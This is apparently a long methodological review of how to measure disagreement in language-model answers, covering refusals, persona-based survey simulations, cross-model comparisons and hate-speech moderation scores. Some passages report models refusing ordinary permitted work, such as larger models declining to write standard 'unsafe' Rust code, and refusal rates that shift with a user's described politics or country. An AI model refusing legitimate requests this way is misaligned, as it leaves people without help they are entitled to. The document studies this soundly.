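The second and third rows give the lowest and highest possible support if every refusal hid a view. If a share *s* of runs end in support for a policy and a share *r* end in refusal, support lies between *s* and *s* + *r*. The range is as wide as the refusal rate, so it is 50 points here but would be 8 in the Napolitan poll if every unsure voter had a hidden view. These bounds don't show that the model has a hidden view.

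Treating refusal as a third answer raises the entropy from 0.72 bits for the 50 answers alone to 1.36 bits for all 100 runs. One bit of that total comes from the even chance of answering or refusing, and only 0.36 bits come from disagreement about euthanasia.

Refusals can also create apparent wording spread. If a second version of the question gets 80 supporting answers, 20 opposing ones and no refusals, support rises from 40 to 80 percent of runs. But among runs that take a position, support is 80 percent for both versions. The rewording changed how often the model answered, but there is no sign that it changed the model's view.

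Bounds show that refusals can't explain the whole difference between Romansh and German in Barmettler's referendum results. In Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, Mistral Large voted yes in 82 percent of its answers but gave no usable answer on 42 percent of the questions. Its support would fall to about 48 percent if all the missing answers were no, and rise to about 90 percent if they were all yes. Even the lower bound is far above the model's 17 percent support in German, where it answered every question. However, Barmettler coded ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so some of the missing answers may have been failures to follow the format.

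Barmettler used a separate questionnaire and replaced missing answers with the neutral midpoint. This treats a refusal as a moderate opinion, which can make a model look more centrist and its answers less varied. Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and tried other replacement values for the rest. The models' overall position remained left of the parliamentary average in those checks.

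### Missing responses on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different facts to different people. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, 100 times per topic, each time with a different description of the user. They then used embeddings to measure how similar each model's responses were to one another.

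Average similarity was lower for two contested topics, abortion access and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict (both 0.84), than for the US trade deficit (0.92). But crime rates among illegal immigrants had the second-highest score, 0.88, and housing costs had the lowest, 0.82. Banyas and colleagues conclude that there is no robust link between controversy and consistency, and suggest that the availability of standard statistics may matter more. They had no human answers for comparison, so the scores can't be used to measure whether models amplify disagreement.

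Of the 37,500 queries, 95 (0.25 percent) still ended in errors after up to five retries. But 67 of those errors (70.5 percent) were on queries about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and all 67 came from two models. Mistral Medium 3.1 failed on 48 of its 100 queries about the conflict and Mistral Saba on 19.

These two models also had by far the lowest similarity scores on the topic, 0.49 and 0.63. Without them, the topic's average rises from 0.84 to about 0.87, slightly above the study's overall average of 0.86. Several of Mistral Medium's outputs were empty or invalid, so the topic's low average may partly reflect missing text rather than models stating different facts.

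Banyas and colleagues say that training or other controls may have made the models avoid the topic, but that this needs further study. It is impossible to tell from errors alone whether the cause was deliberate avoidance or a software fault. The reasons were clearer in 58 responses from Claude 3.5 that expressed discomfort with providing the facts, mostly when the described user was a child.

### Refusals of political requests

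Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models 145 political questions and found that models from China refused substantially more often than others. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between models from China and the others.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the country named in a request affects how often models refuse it. They asked for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organizing a petition, rather than for opinions. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between versions. In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in a fictional place. Four American models refused 23 percent of the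 requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

When Liu and colleagues put the requests to the Chinese-developed models in Chinese instead of English, the gap in outright refusals between China and the foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected in 23 percent of their Chinese responses, compared with 2 percent in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore exaggerate how much more willing these models were to help in Chinese.

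Broad definitions of refusal can include responses that aren't refusals. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 13 languages on sensitive topics, including politics. They found "soft moderation" in 14.3 percent of responses in German and 24.9 percent in Zulu. But they counted evasive replies, partial answers, ethical discussion and false information as soft moderation, so some of the difference could come from models knowing less Zulu rather than being stricter about what they refuse.

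An overall refusal rate can also hide unequal treatment. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared responses to paired prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refused outright at similar rates, 21 and 22 percent. But GPT-OSS-120B refused one prompt in a pair and answered the other in only 4 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for Qwen3.5-122B.

When a model refuses some prompts more often than others, the remaining answers are a selected sample. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict poll results for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump, so its answers can't show how it would have compared the two candidates. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models refused the same political question more often when the prompt included a biography with conservative traits. The researchers reran the refused prompts but also reported the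 refusal rates from the first attempt, which show a difference that the final answers alone would have hidden.

### What to report

Researchers should first report the refusal rate for each model and each version of the prompt. They should distinguish outright refusals from responses that survey both sides or decline to choose one, and report technical failures separately. They should then report the spread among responses that take a position, along with the number of such responses, and finally the bounds.

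For the invented model, the researcher would report that it refused in 50 of 100 runs and supported legalization in 80 percent of the other 50. If the model had an unstated view for or against legalization in every run it refused, support across all 100 runs could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. The variance could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.25. Because that range includes values above and below Gallup's 0.21, the researcher shouldn't claim either amplification or compression for the full set of runs.

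## Asking a model to answer as members of different groups

A persona prompt can widen the gap between two groups' simulated answers and make the answers within each group more alike. Either change makes the groups look more sharply divided than they are. Researchers need to measure the two changes separately, because a remedy for one may not affect the other.

### Building personas from real respondents

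The researcher starts from a survey that recorded people's characteristics along with their opinions, and turns each respondent's characteristics, such as age, education and party, into a persona prompt. The model takes on that persona and answers the survey's questions, with the same answer options, in a new conversation each time. The simulated members of each party have the same mix of ages and incomes as the party's survey respondents, so demographic differences can't explain why the gap between parties differs between the model's answers and the survey's.

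The persona shouldn't include the answer to the question or a close paraphrase of it. If a model writes the description, it may make a person's traits fit together too neatly, which makes the simulated opinions easier to predict. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used only respondents' own answers in its descriptions.

For each question, the researcher divides the gap between groups in the model's answers by the gap in the survey, and does the same with the standard deviation within groups. Running some personas several times shows how much of the model's spread within groups is noise.

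Models often give the most typical answer for a persona, which can widen or narrow the gap between groups. If the parties have opposite majorities and every persona gives its party's majority answer, the gap grows to 100 points. But in Gallup's poll on legal euthanasia, both parties had majorities in favor, so every persona would say yes and the 18-point gap would disappear.

### Party hostility in an early test of ChatGPT

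Political scientists ran an early test of this kind on ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo in 2023. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 rounds of the American National Election Study, a long-running political survey. Each persona included the respondent's demographics, ideology, party and interest in politics. The model produced 30 answers per respondent, rating groups such as Republicans, immigrants and Christians from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

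Across all respondents, the model's average rating of each group was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a generous margin, since a standard deviation covers much of the disagreement between individuals. The problems were larger when the researchers looked at each party separately. Partisan personas rated parties and ideological groups about 10 to 20 points differently, on average, than real partisans did. For example, Democratic personas liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

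A calculation about sample sizes in the same study shows what made the personas look so divided. It uses the difference between each partisan's rating of their own party and of the other party. In 2012, this difference averaged 47.4 points among real partisans. The later surveys put it 7.8 points higher and ChatGPT put it 12.5 points higher, which gives these totals:

| Who answered | Average difference | Standard deviation | Average divided by standard deviation |
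|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.2 | 31.4 | 1.76 |
| ChatGPT | 59.9 | 16.1 | 3.72 |

The last column is about 2.1 times as large for ChatGPT as for people, but the average difference is only 9 percent larger. Most of the apparent polarization comes from ChatGPT's smaller standard deviation, which is about half the human one. The simulated partisans varied much less than real partisans, who differ a great deal in how much they prefer their own side.

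This could badly mislead someone planning a survey. To have a 99 percent chance of detecting the increase in hostility since 2012, a researcher would need 33 partisans based on ChatGPT's figures, but roughly 300 based on the human figures.

The synthetic answers also distorted how people's characteristics relate to their ratings. Of these relationships, 48 percent differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32 percent of the ones that differed had the opposite sign, or about 15 percent of all the relationships. Leaving politics out of the personas made the errors much larger for politically charged groups, such as the parties and Muslims, but removing demographic details had little effect.

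The exaggeration also depended on the model version. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, the same prompt produced less extreme ratings than it had in April, and the coldest ratings changed most.

### A parameter for exaggeration

Researchers can also test whether a model exaggerates group differences without asking it to answer as a member of a group. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on ten questions from the American National Election Study. Most of the questions used a seven-point scale, such as one from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7).

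The survey asked people to place themselves and the two parties on these scales. Jeoung and colleagues could therefore compare the models' estimates with what party supporters said about themselves and with people's guesses about the parties.

They measured exaggeration with a parameter, γ (gamma). If *R* and *D* are the average positions that Republicans and Democrats report for themselves, then

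estimated Republican position = (1 + *γ*)*R* − *γD* = *R* + *γ*(*R* − *D*).

The second form is easier to interpret. It starts from the Republicans' real average and moves away from the Democrats by *γ* times the real gap. The estimate is accurate when *γ* is 0, exaggerates the difference when *γ* is positive, and understates it when *γ* is negative.

Suppose Democrats average 3 and Republicans average 5. With a *γ* of 0.5, the estimate for Republicans is 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If *γ* is also 0.5 for Democrats, their estimate is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the gap grows from 2 points to 4. In general, applying the same *γ* to both parties multiplies the gap by 1 + 2*γ*.

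People's guesses about the parties had an average *γ* of 0.44, so people exaggerate too. GPT-4's average was 0.89. In the example, people would place Republicans at about 5.9 and GPT-4 at about 6.8. The other models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

A *γ* of 1.66 would put the Republicans in the example at 8.3 on a seven-point scale. Averages that high must come from questions where the real gap is smaller, and on such questions a modest error in points produces a large *γ*. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for GPT-4 and 1.16 for people. With only ten questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain. The finding that all six models exaggerated more than people is more convincing, although all six answered the same questions.

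Some of the exaggeration may reflect a real difference between parties and their supporters. Supporters reported their own positions, while the models placed the parties, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters' views. The comparison with people's guesses avoids this problem because those people also placed the parties.

On a questionnaire about moral values, *γ* was lower for most models, ranging from −0.33 to 0.90. Jeoung and colleagues had no human guesses for that questionnaire, so their results can't show whether models exaggerate moral differences more than people do.

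They also tried three corrective prompts. One warned the model about overestimating traits that are more common in one group than in another, another asked for reasons, and the last showed the model its first answer with the warning and asked it to revise. They scored the results with a different measure, κ (kappa). To calculate it, they took the answer that most distinguished one party in the model's responses, found how many times as likely the model was to give it for that party as for the other, and divided by the share of the party's members who actually give it.

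On the political questions, the prompts cut GPT-4's *κ* from 115 to between 25 and 33, but the warning alone raised Llama 3 8B's from 11 to 17. How much a lower *κ* improves accuracy is unclear, because the survey answers had a *κ* of 18, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 were already below that before any correction, even though both had a higher *γ* than people did. A fall in *κ* therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped exaggerating the differences between the parties.

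### Fourteen thousand people and their simulated counterparts

Suchecki and Florès used a single scale to measure both the differences between personas and the spread that remained, which makes their study especially useful for separating the two. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic survey samples. They took 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey, 14,000 in all, and described each by 31 characteristics: their country, nine facts about their life, such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature.

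Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each person, on subjects including trust, immigration, climate change and religion. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0 and GPT-5-mini at its fixed temperature of 1. Each model gave about 210,000 answers.

For each question, Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 characteristics, separately for people and for each model. They tested every prediction on respondents they hadn't used to fit it. They then expressed the results as fractions of the variance in people's answers, so that 1 is the full human variance on a question. By the law of total variance, the variance between profiles and the variance within them add up to the total:

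| Part of the variance | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Both models' answers varied less in total than people's did, but they differed more between personas, which the totals alone don't show. The variance explained by the persona was 3.2 times as large for Gemini as for people, and 2.4 times as large for GPT-5-mini. In standard deviations, the differences between personas were about 1.8 and 1.6 times the human ones. The unexplained variation fell by more than enough to offset this, to a standard deviation 56 percent of the human one for Gemini and 43 percent for GPT-5-mini.

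The regression only approximates the split, because too few people share all 31 characteristics to observe the disagreement within each profile directly. But a more flexible method gave similar results, so combinations of characteristics that the regression missed probably don't explain the difference between people and models.

The results varied widely between questions. On whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, differences between profiles accounted for a variance of 1.22 in both models' answers, compared with 0.23 in people's answers. The models' figure was larger than the total variance in people's answers to that question. Gemini's total variance exceeded the human total on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two.

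Interest in politics showed the opposite pattern. Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80 percent of its personas and GPT-5-mini for 89 percent, while 33 percent of people chose it. Because nearly all personas gave the same answer, groups could differ only a little. The persona explained a variance of 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.21 for people.

### Exaggerated differences and invented ones

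When a persona explains more variance, the model may be exaggerating real differences or creating differences that people with those profiles don't have. To distinguish the two, Suchecki and Florès estimated the average human answer for each profile and measured how steeply the model's answers rose with it. A slope of 1 means the model reproduces real differences at their true size, and a larger slope means it exaggerates them.

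The average slope was 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, so on average GPT-5-mini doesn't exaggerate the differences that people really show. Both models do on some questions, with a slope of 2.0 for Gemini on whether most people can be trusted and 1.3 for GPT-5-mini on obedience. Combining the slopes for individual questions with the study's other figures suggests that about half of the variance explained by Gemini's personas follows the human pattern, as does a little over 40 percent for GPT-5-mini. The rest comes from differences between personas that their real counterparts don't show.

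This helps explain why the models predict individuals poorly. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the people they simulated. A regression fitted to other people's survey answers reached 0.44 using the same characteristics.

Random noise in people's answers can't explain why their characteristics account for so much less variance than in the models' answers. Noise increases the unexplained variance but leaves the explained variance at 0.192. It does lower the share of the total that characteristics explain, which was 19 percent for people, 70 percent for Gemini and 73 percent for GPT-5-mini. But noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical human answer to close that gap.

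A better objection is that the persona descriptions are noisy. If someone chose "like me" for a value partly by accident, that rating predicts their other answers less well, but the model treats it as accurate. Among people, the value ratings contributed 0.072 to the share of variance that the characteristics explained. Even if perfect ratings doubled that contribution, the human total would be 0.264, still far below 0.468.

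The models relied heavily on persona characteristics close in meaning to the question. When they were asked whether the government should reduce income differences, the persona's rating of equal treatment and opportunity accounted for 67 percent of what the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers and 48 percent in Gemini's, but only 14 percent among people. Country mattered most for people. The prompts always listed the values last, just before the question, which may have given them extra weight.

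To test this reliance, Suchecki and Florès hid the three most influential characteristics for each question from GPT-5-mini in 1,000 of the personas. Deleting them cut the explained variance from 0.427 to 0.230. Keeping the labels but replacing the values with "not recorded" cut it to 0.219, so the shorter prompt wasn't the main cause of the drop.

Removing those details did little to restore disagreement among similar people. The unexplained variance rose only from about 0.19 to 0.20, and the answers became more concentrated. The most common answer to each question made up 55 percent of responses on average, up from 45 percent. Shortening a persona may reduce the differences between groups while leaving their members just as uniform.

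Repeating the prompts didn't solve the problem either. Run-to-run variance averaged 0.098 over three runs of 1,000 personas, about 12 percent of the human variance that the characteristics left unexplained. It also can't replace lasting differences of opinion.

### Political posts and false claims

Models also exaggerate when they write in their own words. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models simulate 1,186 users of the social network X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. The models replied to the same posts that the real users had replied to. In one condition, the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it gave the user's username, profile and 30 earlier posts, but no score.

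A classifier labeled each reply as supporting the Republicans, supporting the Democrats or neutral. Giving DeepSeek earlier posts as well as the score made its simulated partisans more consistent, but it also made many of its simulated neutral users partisan. When it simulated Republican users, the share of replies supporting the Republicans rose from about 45 percent to 95 percent. For users whom the researchers had classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent.

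Even a simulation that consistently favors a user's own party can exaggerate that user's partisanship. Nudo and colleagues classed users as Republican if their posts averaged more than 0.25 on a scale where supporting Republicans counts as 1, neutrality as 0 and supporting Democrats as −1. Someone with 30 percent pro-Republican posts and 70 percent neutral ones would qualify. If a model simulating that person gave pro-Republican replies 95 percent of the time, it would be more than three times as partisan as the person.

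The models also overused symbols of political identity. Fewer than 4 percent of the human posts contained a hashtag. When DeepSeek wrote replies based on users' earlier posts, it used some partisan hashtags 10 to 15 times as often as people did, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. But not every model produced caricatures. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' political leanings when it had their earlier posts.

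These results concern partisan expression rather than opinion, since a user who writes neutral posts may still have strong views. The posts in the prompt also came from a collection of election-related material, so the models were given mostly the political side of each user.

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found another sign of exaggeration in their study of belief in false claims, *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*. They used two American surveys and one South Korean survey, with 1,571 respondents in total. Respondents had said how accurate they thought claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics were, and whether they would share them. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The researchers gave several models the respondents' demographics, attitudes, media habits and social contacts, then asked the models the same questions.

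These characteristics explained 4 to 23 percent of the variance in people's answers, but 58 to 87 percent of the variance in the simulated answers. The models also treated believing a claim and sharing it as nearly the same thing, although people sometimes share claims they don't believe. In the climate survey, the correlation between the two was 0.42 for people and about 0.96 for the simulations.

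The gap in explained variance is probably larger than it would be for a single model, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before fitting the regressions. Suppose the persona has the same effect on the answers of ten models and explains half the variance in each model's answers, while the other half is noise that is independent across models. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the persona explains 91 percent of the variance in the averaged answers.

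A high share of explained variance also doesn't prove that the groups moved apart, since less disagreement within groups would raise the share too. Suchecki and Florès's figures distinguish the two cases because they put both the differences between groups and the disagreement within them on the human scale.

The simulations also gave too much weight to the wrong characteristics. In the human data, both attitudes and social contacts helped predict who believed or shared a claim. In the simulated data, leaving out social contacts barely changed the predictions. Someone using the models to study how rumors spread among friends would therefore miss much of the influence of social contacts.

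### Countries that become too similar

Differences between countries can shrink even when other group differences grow. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions as each respondent.

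When Qwen's persona included only age and gender, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was about zero. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. But the simulated averages varied far less between countries than the real ones did. Their standard deviation was 22 percent of the real standard deviation with the country's name and 28 percent with a fuller profile.

Qwen also compressed the spread within each country, but less than the gaps between countries, to about 60 percent of the human standard deviation. Relative to the disagreement within them, the simulated countries were therefore less than half as far apart as the real ones. The ChatGPT test showed the reverse for the parties. In a repeated run, random variation between runs made up 95 percent of the variance within countries, so even the remaining disagreement carried almost no information about individuals.

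The response format may explain some of this compression. Most of Wang's prompts gave the answer scale only as a range of numbers, and Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. In ten of those 11, the numbers ran against the direction of the question. Labeling the two ends of the scale in words largely corrected the order. If the model misread the scale for some personas but not others, the errors would also have pulled the country averages closer together.

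Wang also predicted each country's average from the averages of its regional neighbors, without using a language model. This method ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did, and its typical error was much smaller, at 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen.

Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that the shrinkage depends on the model. Country accounted for a variance of 0.060 among people, 0.037 in GPT-5-mini's answers and 0.087 in Gemini's. In standard deviations, the contribution of country was about a fifth smaller in GPT-5-mini's answers than among people, and about a fifth larger in Gemini's. Both changes are smaller than the one Wang found in Qwen.

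Older evidence that models understate differences between countries is weaker. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models' moral judgments varied much less between countries than survey responses did. However, the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The researchers also calculated the models' scores from the probabilities of phrases such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable," and a given difference in those scores may not match the same difference on a survey scale.

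Party labels may have different effects from country labels because they indicate a person's political views much more directly. Suchecki and Florès's models relied most on the details closest in meaning to the question, and a country's name rarely resembles a question about trust or income. Other details can also interfere with the country label's effect. In Wang's experiment, adding a respondent's political views to a basic persona that included the country's name made Qwen's ranking of countries slightly worse.

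### Richer backstories

One response to exaggerated personas is to give the model a life story instead of a list of traits. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, argue that existing personas mostly answer as outsiders imagine a group's members would, and that longer, more consistent stories bring the answers closer to those the members themselves would give.

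The researchers had base models write the stories as interview transcripts, because post-trained models tend to write in a more uniform voice. The model answered a series of open questions about an invented person's life, with its earlier answers in its context. A second model checked each answer and rejected any that contradicted the story or contained stray text, such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 stories, averaging 2,500 tokens each. The researchers then surveyed the invented people about their age, income, party and other characteristics, and matched them to real survey respondents.

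The test covered how Democrats and Republicans see each other. In one survey, partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Other surveys asked whether each side would undermine democracy to win, and what people thought the other side believed about them. Real partisans exaggerate the other side's hostility, so an accurate simulation should exaggerate it by the same amount.

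Kang and colleagues report that their stories brought the distribution of answers up to 87 percent closer to the human one. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. Like other distances between distributions, it doesn't measure spread. They also found that the sizes of the simulated gaps, which are more direct evidence, closely matched the human ones. On the trait ratings, for example, the human gaps were about 1.6 points, or 2.2 standard deviations.

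Invented life stories can make two simulated Republicans differ for reasons that a list of traits would leave out. But these differences are only plausible, because the stories don't describe the real respondents they stand for. The method is better for simulating a population than for predicting what a particular person thinks.

Adding true information about real people has had mixed results. Suchecki and Florès cite a large study in which simulations based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions matched that person with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations based only on demographics. They also cite research in which two-hour interviews improved predictions more clearly. The form of the information may matter more than the amount. Nudo and colleagues found that a person's own words can also make the simulation more extreme.

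### Adding lasting differences

Adding variation within groups that are too uniform can create a new error if the differences between personas stay exaggerated. To match people, the unexplained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers would have to rise from 0.147 to 0.808. If the variance explained by the persona stayed at 0.468, the total would be 1.276, or 28 percent more than the human total, and the model would amplify overall disagreement instead of compressing it. The explained variance also has to fall toward 0.192, and the remaining differences between personas have to match those between real people.

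Reweighting the simulated answers can bring their average closer to a survey's, but it can't add opinions that no persona expressed. Raising the temperature may produce more varied answers, but the extra variation would again change from run to run.

In November 2026, Bang and colleagues proposed latent-predisposition personas, which are meant to make simulated respondents more varied and more reliable. A latent predisposition is an underlying leaning that shapes many of a person's answers but doesn't appear in a demographic description. Two personas with the same age, education and party could then disagree, and each could give the same answer when asked again.

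Whether such a method works depends on how closely its answers match people's on three measures: the gap between parties, the standard deviation within each party, and how much of that variation persists when the same respondents answer again. Party gaps as wide as those Bang and colleagues measured in their models would clearly exaggerate the real ones, even if the personas within each party disagreed as much and as consistently as real people do.

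## Putting the same question to different models

Two models can give opposite answers to the same question and stick to them. But in studies that gave people the same task, capable models usually disagreed with each other about as much as people did, or less.

### Running the comparison

Every model should get the same prompt, with the same answer options and, where the interfaces allow it, the same temperature. Each model should also answer several times. If two models each say yes in 70 percent of runs, a researcher who runs each once will see them disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing each model's share of yes answers over many runs avoids mistaking variation between runs for a difference between models.

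The researcher should report how many models were tested and how many developers they came from, because models from one company tend to resemble each other. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenarios, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The ratings clustered by developer. *MillStone* found a similar pattern in how arguments change models' positions. The effects of individual arguments had a median correlation of 0.72 between models from the same family and 0.51 between those from different families.

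Suppose a panel has five models from each of two companies and one from each of two others. If all five models from one company say no and the rest say yes, the panel's Gini impurity is 0.49. Counting each company once gives a 3–1 split and a Gini impurity of 0.38.

The human benchmark is agreement among people given the same instructions and material. Average agreement between pairs is the safest measure, because unanimity becomes rarer as a panel grows. If each panel member independently gives the usual answer 90 percent of the time, two members agree on 82 percent of questions, but five all agree on only 59 percent.

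### Three hundred thousand conflicts between values

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* is the largest comparison. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. They also created versions in which the user clearly favored one of the two values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, and they analyzed a varied subset of about 300,000.

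Five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then placed the twelve models' responses on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of these placements for whichever value divides the models more:

*D* = max(SD₁, SD₂).

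If six models score 2 and the other six score 5, *D* is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. In more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total, most of the models diverged substantially.

The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so that share doesn't estimate how often models disagree in ordinary use. It also can't show amplification, because nobody asked people how they would respond.

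Some of the disagreement was about whether to help at all. In the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10 percent of requests, and o3 refused outright more often than other models. Some refusals were plainly mistaken. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in Rust, an ordinary feature of that programming language, while smaller models wrote it.

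### Disagreement and broken rules

The researchers then tested whether disagreement points to problems in a model specification. They checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed public one they could find. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) assessed each response. The researchers flagged a response if a majority of the judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear.

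| Scenarios | At least one response flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The study's headline figure, that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagreed, covers only cases in which all five OpenAI models failed. The rate of such cases was 4.6 times as high in the bottom row as in the random sample. A finer breakdown shows it rising from 0.7 percent of the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7 percent of those with the most, so at least one model usually passed even in the most disputed scenarios.

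The researchers focus on joint failures because these suggest a fault in the rules. If five models respond differently, at least one should satisfy a clear specification. In one example, providing some potentially risky information would break a safety rule, but withholding it would break the instruction to assume good intentions.

The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the disputed requests were harder. In the random sample, all five responses failed in about 5 percent of the scenarios with at least one flagged response. Among the scenarios that most divided OpenAI's models, that share was about 6 percent. Scenarios where all five responses failed therefore increased only a little faster than scenarios where at least one did, which greater difficulty alone might explain.

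The judges also often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge accepted the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate for omitting established theories.

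The researchers attribute most of the judges' disagreements to different readings of the rules rather than oversights. The violation rate therefore depends heavily on how one combines the verdicts. If a single judge is enough to flag a response, the share of joint failures in the most disputed scenarios rises from 9.7 to 49.4 percent.

To compare the models' characters, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus name the values that distinguished each model's response from the others, then sorted these values into 26 categories. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility, OpenAI models for efficiency, and Gemini models for emotional depth. Business effectiveness appeared 4.5 times as often in some models' responses as in others', but it didn't distinguish one company's models from another's.

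Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave responses that were very different from nearly all the others. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 named Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden. The unusual Claude responses tended to be stricter. For example, three Claude models declined to just give a user the code for a programming assignment. A Claude model did the labeling, so these character profiles need checking with a different judge.

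### Seven hate-speech detectors

Disagreement between models has more immediate consequences when a platform uses one to remove posts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems from five companies. Three were specialized services (OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints and Google's Perspective API), and four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

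Each test sentence combined "all" or "some," one of 125 groups, one of about 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, one of 70 phrases inciting hostility or harm. Using every combination gave 958,500 sentences. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so a system's average scores for two groups could differ only because of the groups' names.

The systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1. Their overall averages ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation endpoint, and the gaps for particular groups were sometimes larger:

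| Target of the sentences | Lowest average | Highest average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.417 | 0.943 | 0.526 |
| Christians | 0.588 | 0.970 | 0.382 |
| Asians | 0.627 | 0.999 | 0.372 |
| Black people, referred to by the most severe slur | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.190 |

For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between systems was above 0.2.

Scores varied most for groups defined by education, interests or social class, and least for those defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. The standard deviation was 60 percent larger for education (0.311) than for sexual orientation (0.194). Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822, which leaves less room for variation than education's average of 0.557. The largest possible standard deviation for an average of *m* is √(*m*(1 − *m*)), or 0.38 for sexual orientation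 and 0.50 for education. As a share of that maximum, education's standard deviation is about 23 percent larger. These figures also seem to combine differences between sentences with differences between systems.

Two systems can give very different scores and still make identical decisions. They can also make opposite decisions from the same score if their thresholds differ. Mistral's endpoint flags sentences that score above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both scored at 0.5.

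The endpoints differed more clearly on positive sentences. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them an average of 0.03. Mistral's endpoint apparently responds to which group a sentence mentions, and OpenAI's to how the sentence describes that group.

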